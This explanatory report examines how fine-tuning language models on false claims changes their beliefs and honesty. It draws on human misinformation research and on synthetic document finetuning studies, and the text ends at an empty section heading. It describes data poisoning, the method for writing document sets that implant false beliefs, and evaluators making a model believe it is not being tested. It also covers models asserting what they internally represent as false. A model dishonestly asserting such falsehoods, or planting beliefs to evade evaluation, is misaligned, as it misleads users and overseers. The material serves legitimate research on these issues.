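# How training on false statements changes what a language model believes and how honest it is

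## What does it mean for a language model to believe something or to be honest?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, some of which is false. Websites repeat rumours and old mistakes, and attackers can plant false documents where a developer will collect them, which is one form of data poisoning. Researchers also train models on falsehoods deliberately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives one reason, which is that an evaluator may want to see how a model behaves when it accepts as fact that it is not being tested.

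How training on false statements affects a language model is an open question. It may only replace a correct fact with a wrong one. It may also make the model less accurate about other things, or lead it to assert what it represents internally as false. A wrong answer looks the same in all of these cases, so the main task is to find out what produced it.

### How a false sentence changes a model

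A model's knowledge sits in its weights, billions of numbers that turn any input text into a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts them. At each position in a training text, the procedure looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss:

loss = −ln p(next token | preceding text)

Then it nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

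Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and Berlin 0.001. If the training sentence ends in "Paris", the loss is about 0.05 and the weights barely change. If it ends in "Berlin", the loss is about 6.9 and the weights change much more, making Berlin more likely. The calculation is the same whether the sentence is true or false, and the false one causes the larger change only because the model found it less likely. The surrounding text can still matter. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models settled conflicts between training texts by how often a claim appeared or how trustworthy its source looked. But the models learned to do this from text, and the training procedure doesn't check claims against the world.

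Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining uses a very large general corpus, and continued pretraining applies the same objective to more plain documents. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, uses questions paired with example answers and usually computes the loss only on the answers. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, which is a small correction to each large weight matrix W. The corrected matrix is W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 64, B and A together contain about half a million trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million numbers in W.

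Experiments on false statements differ in the kind of text they train on. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, mostly continue pretraining on short sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Slocum and colleagues use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of machine-written articles and textbook passages that all assume a chosen claim is true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, train adapters on questions paired with wrong answers. The difference may matter for honesty, because a question with a wrong answer trains the model to give the falsehood as its own reply, while a document teaches it what texts about France contain.

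### Four ways to measure a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough, a claim that can at least be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. For each case, they used some of the responses to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

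So the word "belief" is useful for capable models, at least on uncertain yes-or-no questions. In this report, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it, defends it and represents it internally as it represents true claims. Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted fact meets these criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes a comparable standard for internal representations, based on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. No single measurement covers all of this, so researchers rely on four kinds of measurement.

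The simplest way to test what a model believes is to ask it an open question and read the answer, but the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Tian and Rizoiu trained one Llama model on false capitals for 12 countries. It gave the false capital for 6 of them when the prompt asked for a city, and for 11 when the prompt asked for a sentence. A deeper problem, which Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge about their own method, is that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a claim or has learned to go along with it.

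Researchers can instead compare the probabilities of competing answers without letting the model write anything. Tian and Rizoiu take the average log-probability per token of each candidate, L, and compute the preference for the false one:

r = exp(L_false) / (exp(L_false) + exp(L_true))

Above one half, the model favours Berlin. This number is more sensitive than a written answer if one looks at its exact value, not just at whether it is above one half. In one small model, the true answer's lead shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 log units per token on the facts that still passed the test. A model may also write the candidate that scores lower. In 10 of the 17 cases where the Llama model asserted a false capital, the true capital had the higher score. The LessWrong post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* compares measures of this kind and finds that a multiple-choice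 knowledge test barely separates real belief from a weaker baseline, while open answers separate them better.

A belief should also affect how the model performs other tasks. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked the model to write code for a smart oven. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. Direct and indirect tests can give very different results. Across eight models, the false capital won at least 95.8 per cent of direct comparisons, but the game picked it in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of rounds.

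A task may fail to reveal a belief because the model can reach the answer without using that belief. One model that had learned that London is the capital of France still answered "the euro" when asked which currency is used in the French capital. When told to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "pound sterling". A model can also fail a task because it has lost the skill the task requires. A Llama model trained only on *true* capitals answered all 12 factual questions correctly but repeated the same irrelevant passage in response to all 768 decision prompts.

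Last come truthfulness probes, which look inside. Researchers run true and false statements through the model and record its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the simplest version, which the LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* uses, they subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

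A new statement with activations a then gets the score σ(wᵀa), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the statement resembles the true ones.

It is hard to tell what a probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that probes track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the training labels record what is true in the world, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. Papers also disagree about how well probes work on sentences unlike those they were trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task fail on very different ones, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) cites probes that failed on negations of their training sentences. But *Probing the Geometry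 of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements worked well on logical variations and question answering, though it leaves open whether the model uses what the probe detects. A probe reading therefore deserves some weight if someone has checked the probe on similar sentences, and not much otherwise.

### Error, hallucination and dishonesty

Imagine three models that have all trained on "The capital of France is Berlin", and all answer "Berlin" when a user asks.

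In one case, the training has worked completely and the model represents Berlin as the capital. When it gives that answer, it is sincerely reporting a false belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this inaccuracy.

In another case, the training has made the model less sure of what it knew and left it with no settled answer, so "Berlin" is a guess. This is the typical hallucination, a confident false answer given without intent to mislead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such answers to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Many writers would also call the sincere error a hallucination, while some studies look only at what the model used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, tracks facts that the model knew before fine-tuning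 and that the new training left out.

The remaining model is dishonest because it still represents Paris as the capital but says Berlin. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly distinguishes honesty, which depends on the system's own beliefs, from truthfulness, which is a match between statements and the world.

The four measures should separate the cases roughly as follows.

| Measure | Error | Hallucination | Dishonesty |
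|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Berlin, however one asks | Berlin this time, perhaps Madrid or Paris the next | Berlin |
| Probability of competing answers | Berlin well ahead of Paris | Neither far ahead | Paris ahead, at least when the format differs from the training |
| Later task, such as directions from Marseille to the capital | A route to Berlin | A route that changes between attempts | A route to Paris, unless the task invites the same falsehood |
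| Truthfulness probe | "Berlin" scores as true, "Paris" as false | Both near the middle | "Paris" scores as true, "Berlin" as false |

A real model may not fit any column of the table. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers, it wrote wrong answers to new questions of the same kind but still favored the true ones in multiple choice. The probe also separated false answers from true ones less well than it had before the training.

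Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the speaker intends the listener to believe it, and it is hard to see that intent in a model that says "Berlin" because its training examples did. This report leaves out intent and calls a model dishonest if it asserts something it represents as false. A sceptic could fairly call some of those cases compliance. The charge of dishonesty is stronger when the model also asserts falsehoods on subjects that the training didn't cover. It also requires some way to measure what the model represents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack such a measure.

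### Three outcomes and a control

Training on a false statement could affect only that belief and what follows from it. The model would believe that Berlin is the capital of France, make inferences from that, and otherwise answer as before. Training could instead make the model less accurate in general, so that it does worse on anatomy or algebra but still reports whatever it represents as true. Or it could make the model more broadly dishonest, so that it says false things about unrelated matters while still representing the right answer internally. This last outcome overlaps with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. The outcomes can also occur together.

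Error and dishonesty both lower a model's exam score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Ren and colleagues instead ask a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that rewards a false statement. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answer. Accuracy was a poor measure of honesty. In a comparison of 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation with compute of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

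A second problem is that any further training can damage a model. *What happens when you train models on false facts* measured the gap between a probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements. The gap was 0.88 in the original model and fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts. Training on neutral dialogues left it at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not be what caused the drop.

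The remedy is a matched true control: a second copy of the model that trains in the same way on the same texts, except that the target statements are true. Say the original model scores 80 on a general exam, the copy trained on true statements scores 74 and the copy trained on false ones scores 72. The total fall then splits in two:

(false − base) = (true − base) + (false − true)

(72 − 80) = (74 − 80) + (72 − 74)

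−8 = −6 − 2

Six of the eight points come from the training as such, and only two from the falsity of the statements.

Real results can be more lopsided than that. Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of a Qwen model on documents that gave Spain's capital as either Madrid or Beijing, then gave both a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The original model scored 77.35 per cent, the Madrid copy 73.28 and the Beijing copy 72.97. The false content therefore accounts for only 0.31 points of the 4.39-point fall, and the 95 per cent interval around that 0.31 includes zero. Comparison with the Madrid copy can also reveal damage that a before-and-after comparison would miss. When the exam prompt included five worked examples, the Beijing copy scored 72.08, almost the same as the original model's 72.07 but 1.16 points below the Madrid copy's 73.24.

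One pair of models is weak evidence. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with two new random seeds, the differences were −0.35 and +10.45 points. The second was so large because that Madrid copy had fallen to 61 per cent. They therefore trained a second truthful copy for their guessing game, to measure how much two truthful models disagree.

Another weakness cannot be fixed with more runs, because it arises when a true control restates what the model already knows, as it usually does. Training on the sentence about Paris then barely changes the weights, while training on the sentence about Berlin changes them a lot. As a result, the last term of the formula includes both the effect of falsity and the effect of learning anything new or contrary to earlier training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues observe that, to a model, a genuine update that contradicts its earlier knowledge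 looks the same as a false fact. Separating the two effects would require a control made of true statements that the model has not yet learned.

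## What does false information do to human memory?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what false information does to people's memory. Someone who sees an accident and later reads a false detail about it may report having seen that detail. Psychologists call this loss of accuracy the misinformation effect. The true memory may be gone, or the person may still have it but base their answer on something else. In trying to explain the effect, researchers have devised tests that also work on language models with some adjustment.

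### The first experiments

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed had little influence on the answers. Students estimated an average of 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one at 40.

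The verb may have swayed students who were hesitating between 30 and 40 without changing their memory of the crash. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 no question about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32 per cent of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group and 12 per cent of those not asked about speed. The difference remained among students who had given similar speed estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learn afterwards, and may end up unable to tell which source a detail came from.

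*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known version of the experiment. In it, 195 students saw 30 slides of a red Datsun that stops at a junction, turns and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or the yield sign). For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. Twenty minutes later, all the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen from each pair. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75 per cent chose correctly. Only 41 per cent did so when the question had named the wrong sign, and guessing would have given about 50 per cent.

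Part of that 34-point gap arises because a question that names the right sign also reminds people of it. A follow-up with 90 students included a group whose question mentioned no sign. Scores were 70 per cent after an accurate question, 63 per cent after a neutral one and 43 per cent after a misleading one. In this comparison, the false detail lowered scores by about 20 points and the reminder raised them by about 7, though groups of 30 are too small to estimate the split precisely.

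A larger experiment with 648 students varied the timing of the misleading question. When it came straight after the slides, 46 per cent later chose the right sign, compared with 31.5 per cent when it came just before the test, up to a week later. Loftus and colleagues presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But they acknowledged that their data could not show whether the false sign had altered the memory of the true one or formed a second, stronger memory beside it.

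### Did the memory change, or only the answer?

Elizabeth Loftus at first favoured the idea of overwriting, in which the yield sign replaces the stop sign in memory and the original no longer exists. Another possibility is that people remember the stop sign but go along with the questionnaire. The follow-up experiment tested this by telling students afterwards that their questions might have named a sign, then asking them both what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the seventeen students who had read the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two (12 per cent) now reported both signs correctly.

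That makes deliberate compliance unlikely for most people. But Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza showed in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985) that the effect could arise with no compliance and no damage to memory. People saw slides of a maintenance man with a tool, say a hammer, and then read an account that called it a screwdriver. Suppose a test asks them to choose between the two tools, and 40 people in every 100 remember the hammer whatever they read later. If the account doesn't mention a screwdriver, the other 60 guess and 30 of them guess right, so 70 answer correctly. If it does, perhaps 30 of those 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and sensibly choose it. The remaining 30 guess, 15 of them correctly, so the total drops to 55 although nobody has lost a memory of the hammer.

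McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. Their modified version offers the hammer and a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the text. People who remember only the screwdriver now have to guess like everyone else who forgot the hammer. If m is the share of people who remember the hammer, then

score = m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2

So the score falls below 70 only if the false account has reduced the number of people who remember the hammer to fewer than 40 in 100. In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between people who were misled and people who were not, and concluded that there was no evidence of damage to memory. The usual effect returned when they used the original test on the same materials.

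The modified test is not very sensitive to memory loss. If the false account erases the hammer for 10 people in 100, the score drops by only 5 points, because half of those 10 guess right anyway, and a small experiment can easily miss a drop of that size. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled 44 published comparisons that had used the modified test. Only 14 had found a significant effect on their own. Together they showed a small but statistically reliable difference, with 71.7 per cent correct for misled items and 75.8 per cent for the others. By the formula, the share of people who remembered the original fell from about 52 to about 43 per cent, a loss of roughly one memory in six. The true figure may be smaller, since researchers may have been reluctant to publish results in which the misled group did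 better.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, noticed that a person can also pass the modified test by knowing what they did *not* see. They asked 72 students about each item separately. If the slides had shown a Coke can and the text had mentioned 7-Up, they asked about Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist, a brand that had appeared in neither. Misled students recognised the Coke 43 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for students who had read only about a "soft drink". Both groups correctly rejected Sunkist 76 per cent of the time, so a test that made them choose between Coke and Sunkist would have hidden this difference. Of the misled students, 19 per cent accepted both Coke and 7-Up, about twice as many as accepted Coke and a brand that was in neither the slides nor the text, so at least some people had both versions in memory.

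Memories that come back are even harder to reconcile with the idea that new information overwrites old. *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect* (Ayers and Reder, 1998) discusses a 1996 experiment by Windschitl in which people saw a series of faces, then saw a similar face for some of them, and finally took a modified test. Recognition of the faces with no similar face fell from 74.8 per cent after 45 minutes to 69.1 per cent after 48 hours, while recognition of the others rose from 63.2 to 68.6 per cent. Ayers and Reder explain this as competition between two memories. A new memory fades fast at first and slowly later, so after two days the second face has lost most of the advantage of being recent. They wrote that the field was by then close to agreeing that several memories exist side by side, though not on how they compete.

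The agreement has not held completely. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the timing experiment online, with a car accident filmed in the game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. The effect appeared again, but it was smaller when participants had four options and could bet points on their confidence, so a wish to give the expected answer explains part of it. When the researchers reversed the order of the original and the misleading events, the effect disappeared. They take this as support for theories in which a newer memory overwrites an older one or blocks access to it, over theories in which people recall whichever memory is more active. But they warn that the change of order may itself have caused the result.

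The effect is among the best established in the study of memory, though its cause is still in dispute. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants and reports an average loss of accuracy of 0.735 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. Warning people after they have seen the false information reduces the effect. A warning can't restore an erased memory, but it can stop someone from choosing a detail they only read about. The most likely interpretation of the evidence is that biased answering accounts for a good part of the original effect, that false information also causes some real interference with memory, and that the memory of the true version often survives.

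### Lost sources, failed corrections and repetition

Someone can also remember both signs and be sincerely wrong about which one they saw. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes an explanation for such errors. People work out where a memory came from by judging its qualities, such as how much visual detail it has, rather than by reading a stored label, and sometimes they judge wrongly. Lindsay and Johnson had found some support for this in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989). People who were just asked whether an item had been in a picture often accepted items they had only read about. The error went away when the test asked whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither.

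Repeating false information makes memory errors more likely. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people received a false suggestion about a filmed burglary once or three times. They accepted it more often after three exposures, and more often still if the exposures came in different forms.

Repetition also affects beliefs unrelated to a witnessed event. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how true 60 plausible statements were, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some of the statements appeared every time, and the students rated these as truer with each session, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process and mistake the ease for a sign of truth.

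Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, using a separate quiz to check what people knew. One of their statements called the short pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari. Apparently people don't always consult what they know before they judge a sentence. In a 1979 eyewitness experiment, Loftus found that people resisted details that blatantly contradicted what they had seen. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* and did not find the resistance, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

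False information can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained, for example, why there had been so much smoke. The influence was weaker if the correction included another cause for the fire, presumably because a denial alone leaves the fire unexplained. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, reports that the effect of misinformation remaining after correction is large, at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The remaining effect was larger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing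 the false claim.

### What each account predicts for a model

Each explanation of the human results leads to a different expectation for language models, for example for one that had learned that Paris is the capital of France and was then trained on texts that give Berlin as the capital.

| Account | Prediction for the model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Paris ranks no higher than cities that were never a candidate, and relearning it takes as much training as learning a new fact | Paris comes back after a change of prompt or a little unrelated training |
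| Coexistence | Paris and Berlin both stay well ahead of other cities, and the prompt decides which one wins | Paris sinks to the level of any other wrong city |
| Biased answering | The model says "Berlin" to questions like those in its training, while truthfulness probes and unfamiliar tasks still favour Paris | Probes and unfamiliar tasks favour Berlin too |
| Loss of source | The model comes to assert the claim even if the training texts call it fiction or rumour | Such labels keep the model from asserting it |
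| Persistence after correction | After training on a correction, the model answers "Paris" but still plans a journey to Berlin | Direct answers and later tasks recover together |
| Repetition | The preference for Berlin grows with each exposure, however well the model knew Paris, and varied texts work better than copies | Further exposures make no difference, or well-known facts do not move |

Several of these can be true of the same model. It could retain both "Paris" and "Berlin", lose the source of "Berlin", and favor "Berlin" more strongly after each repetition. But overwriting and coexistence can't both be true of the same fact. These two matter most for honesty, because the answer "Berlin" can hardly be dishonest once the model has lost "Paris".

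The modified test carries over well. Instead of asking the model to choose between Paris and Berlin, researchers can compare Paris with a third city, say Madrid, with L again the average log-probability per token:

d = L_Paris − L_Madrid

If d is much smaller after training on Berlin than after training on texts that name no capital, the false texts have weakened the true answer itself. A copy trained on the true capital would be the wrong comparison because its texts repeat that the capital is Paris, just as the accurate question reminded students of the sign. The test measures probabilities directly, so lucky guesses cannot hide half of the loss.

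There is a mathematical reason to expect some weakening. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If one could adjust the scores directly, a small training step on the word "Berlin" would change the score of each token j by

Δz_j = η (y_j − p_j)

where p_j is the token's current probability, η is the step size, and y_j is 1 for Berlin and 0 for everything else. Say Paris starts at 0.95, Berlin at 0.001 and Madrid at 0.002. Berlin's score then rises by 0.999η, Paris's falls by 0.95η, and Madrid's falls by only 0.002η. The training pushes down the true answer in particular, for no other reason than that the model was confident in it.

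In this simplified picture, Paris never drops below Madrid, because the downward push on Paris shrinks along with its probability. The push also fades as Berlin approaches certainty. So the true answer could lose most of its lead over cities like Madrid but still stay ahead of them. Real training changes weights that the answers share, not a separate score for each one, so only experiments can show how much of the lead remains.

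### Where the comparison fails

The misinformation effect concerns memory of a single event, such as which sign a witness saw. A language model has no such event to recall. It learned the capital of France from countless texts, and ordinary training keeps no separate record of where each text came from. Losing track of a source is a memory error in a person, but it is close to normal for a model unless the texts name their sources and the model learns to use that information.

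The strengths of the memories differ just as much. Students saw each slide for about three seconds, and those whose questions mentioned no sign were guessing by the second day. The false sign appeared only once, in one of 20 questions. Memories of both the true and the false information are far stronger in a model, which may have seen the true fact thousands of times before someone trains it on thousands of documents that contradict it. The human experiments can suggest what kinds of outcome to look for in a model, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how large an effect to expect.

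Time has no direct equivalent in a language model either. A person's memories fade at different rates even when the person does nothing in particular, and Ayers and Reder explain the recovery of the faces this way. A model's weights don't change until someone trains it again. The nearest thing to a delay is further training on other subjects, which might weaken the newer association and let the older one return, or might damage both.

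Experimenters who study human memory try to remove biased answering, because they want to measure what people remember. But fine-tuning a model on questions with wrong answers teaches it this bias, so the prediction is more informative for a model trained only on documents.

The illusory truth effect is the closest match to training on false statements among the effects that involve misinformation. It concerns general knowledge, requires no witnessed event, and results from repetition, and Fazio and colleagues found it even when people already knew the correct fact. But repetition only slightly raises people's ratings of how true a false sentence is, whereas training may replace a model's answer altogether. The warehouse fire study is a better comparison for corrections because it separates what people say when asked directly from what they use when they reason.

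Training itself looks more like an older laboratory task, which Tversky and Tuchin, and also Ayers and Reder, connect with the misinformation effect. People learn a list that pairs words with responses, then a second list that pairs the same words with new responses. The second list makes the first harder to recall. If the old and new responses only competed, most errors should be the new response given in place of the old one. In 1940, Melton and Irwin pointed out that people more often gave no answer at all, and argued that learning the second list must also undo some of the learning of the first. This suggests recording which wrong answers a model gives, as well as how many. If it gave the false answer it was trained on, "Berlin", that would point to competition or replacement. If it said Madrid, or a different city each time, that would suggest that the training had weakened the old fact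 without putting the new one in its place.

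## Do models believe the false statements they are trained on?

Synthetic document finetuning, the best-studied way to train a false claim into a language model, works well for claims that the model finds plausible. Models trained this way assert the claim, reason from it and defend it, so they meet most of the working definition of belief. Their acceptance of absurd claims is less stable. A model may solve physics problems with a false law of gravity, then reject that law when shown the true one beside it.

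### Building a world around the claim

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which one language model writes the texts that another trains on. For example, the researchers might want a model to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

1. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. They call it the universe context. In the cake's world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
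2. A language model picks out the key facts and lists types of document that might mention each one, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It thinks up specific documents of each type.
4. It writes several versions of each.
5. It criticises every draft and rewrites it, to remove contradictions and leftovers such as unfilled placeholders for names.

Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the drafts made a drastic difference, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts was not given the universe context, so the rewriting had been repairing unusually poor drafts. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

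A claim alone leaves related facts unspecified, such as whether a year is still 365 days long if gravity follows a different law. The universe context can specify these facts in advance, so that thousands of documents don't contradict each other about them.

Slocum and colleagues refined the method six months later. They generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, for roughly $80 per claim. A model trained only on these documents tends to bring up the claim when it isn't relevant. For example, after learning a false story about the drug Relyvrio, it may mention Relyvrio when asked a general question about how American regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents. They also put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document and exclude the tag from the loss. The model still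 learns what the documents contain, but brings it up mainly when it sees the tag, which users never type.

### Twenty-four claims and two rival methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims into classes by how plausible a model should find them. The classes refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends.

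| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

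The cake claim counts as egregious, since recipes everywhere contradict it.

Results for the first class are hard to interpret because the model has no earlier knowledge of these events for training to replace. Slocum and colleagues also chose surprising events, so the false version, in which nothing much happened, was often more plausible to the model even before training. The other three classes are better evidence that training can replace knowledge the model already had.

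For comparison, they tried two other ways of changing what a model says. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 20 prompts for each claim, all as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers kept the most effective. The other was AlphaEdit, a method that edits the weights directly. It treats a layer of the model as a lookup table, in which the activations k for a subject retrieve information about it. It then looks for a change Δ to the layer's weight matrix W such that

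(W + Δ)k ≈ v

ΔK₀ ≈ 0

where v encodes the new answer and K₀ holds the activations for a large sample of other text. The first condition makes the cake's baking temperature retrieve 450 instead of 350. The second leaves the layer's output for everything else almost unchanged.

Direct editing did badly on nearly every test, perhaps partly because AlphaEdit was poorly suited to the task. It links one short subject to one short answer, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each universe context into single sentences to use it. Many of those sentences still had long, complicated subjects. Generating more rewrites of each claim didn't help consistently.

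### Putting the claim to use

Slocum and colleagues gave the model practical tasks, such as building a web page with a sample recipe, to see whether it would use 450°F without a reminder. They also asked about consequences of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. The most indirect test used Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from known ones. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

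Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. For the practical jobs and the Fermi estimates, it was told to count only answers with specific details from one version or the other. The analysis then left out ambiguous answers. If 40 answers in 100 fit the false claim, 10 fit the true one and 50 are unclear, the reported rate is 80 per cent, or 40 of the 50 clear answers.

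Models trained on synthetic documents used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, though less often when the claims were egregious. Some models applied the claims to distant topics. One model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another was trained on the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices linked by Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, it recommended the courses and cited the invented researcher credited with the discovery. In small models, training on a false claim can also change unrelated beliefs, as *What happens when you train models on false facts* found with a 3-billion-parameter model.

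But models that were only given the false claims in a prompt did about as well on these tests. With the Fibonacci story in its system prompt, the original Llama gave nearly the same advice about the finance degree and cited the same invented studies. Using a claim therefore isn't enough to show that a model believes it.

### Defending it under pressure

The two methods give different results when someone challenges the model. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When asked about the Kansas vote, the model with the false story in its prompt replied that voters had in fact defeated the amendment, while the model trained on synthetic documents repeated that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. Across the 24 claims, this instruction reduced belief a good deal in the prompted models but only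 slightly in the trained ones.

Slocum and colleagues also showed models a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. Trained models usually failed to find the error unless the claim was egregious. In a third test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models often argued back, using details from the universe context. For example, when the second model objected that such a narrow vote in Kansas could hardly have changed the law immediately, the trained model attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented story.

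That opponent mostly attacked the story's logic, and evidence was more effective. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true version, the trained models' belief in the false one fell substantially. This doesn't show that the belief was shallow, because the original model could be swayed in the other direction. For most classes of claim, it gave false answers after a search returned the false account about as often as the trained models gave true answers after a search returned the true one. Models of this kind seem to defer to a detailed source in their context, whatever they learned before.

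Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false claims, even though it gives a model more chances to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this on six of the claims with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and in some runs forced it to reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to about 1,200. The model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F considered 350°F, acknowledged that it was common advice, and still settled on 450°F. Models changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

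One explanation is that the models had nothing better to rely on. Another, which Slocum and colleagues raise, is that nobody had trained them to question their beliefs while reasoning. Across three model families with between 1 and 72 billion weights, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with model size, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, accepted them especially readily. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the trend is only weak evidence about models that reason for much longer.

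Models defended egregious claims much less well. In their hardest test, Wang and colleagues showed the model the true and false universe contexts side by side and asked it to reason about which was more likely. Scores fell steadily as claims became less plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on a false inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem but picked the real one in this comparison. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that neither training nor prompting made a model reliably prefer egregious claims once it could see the alternative.

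### What the probes detect

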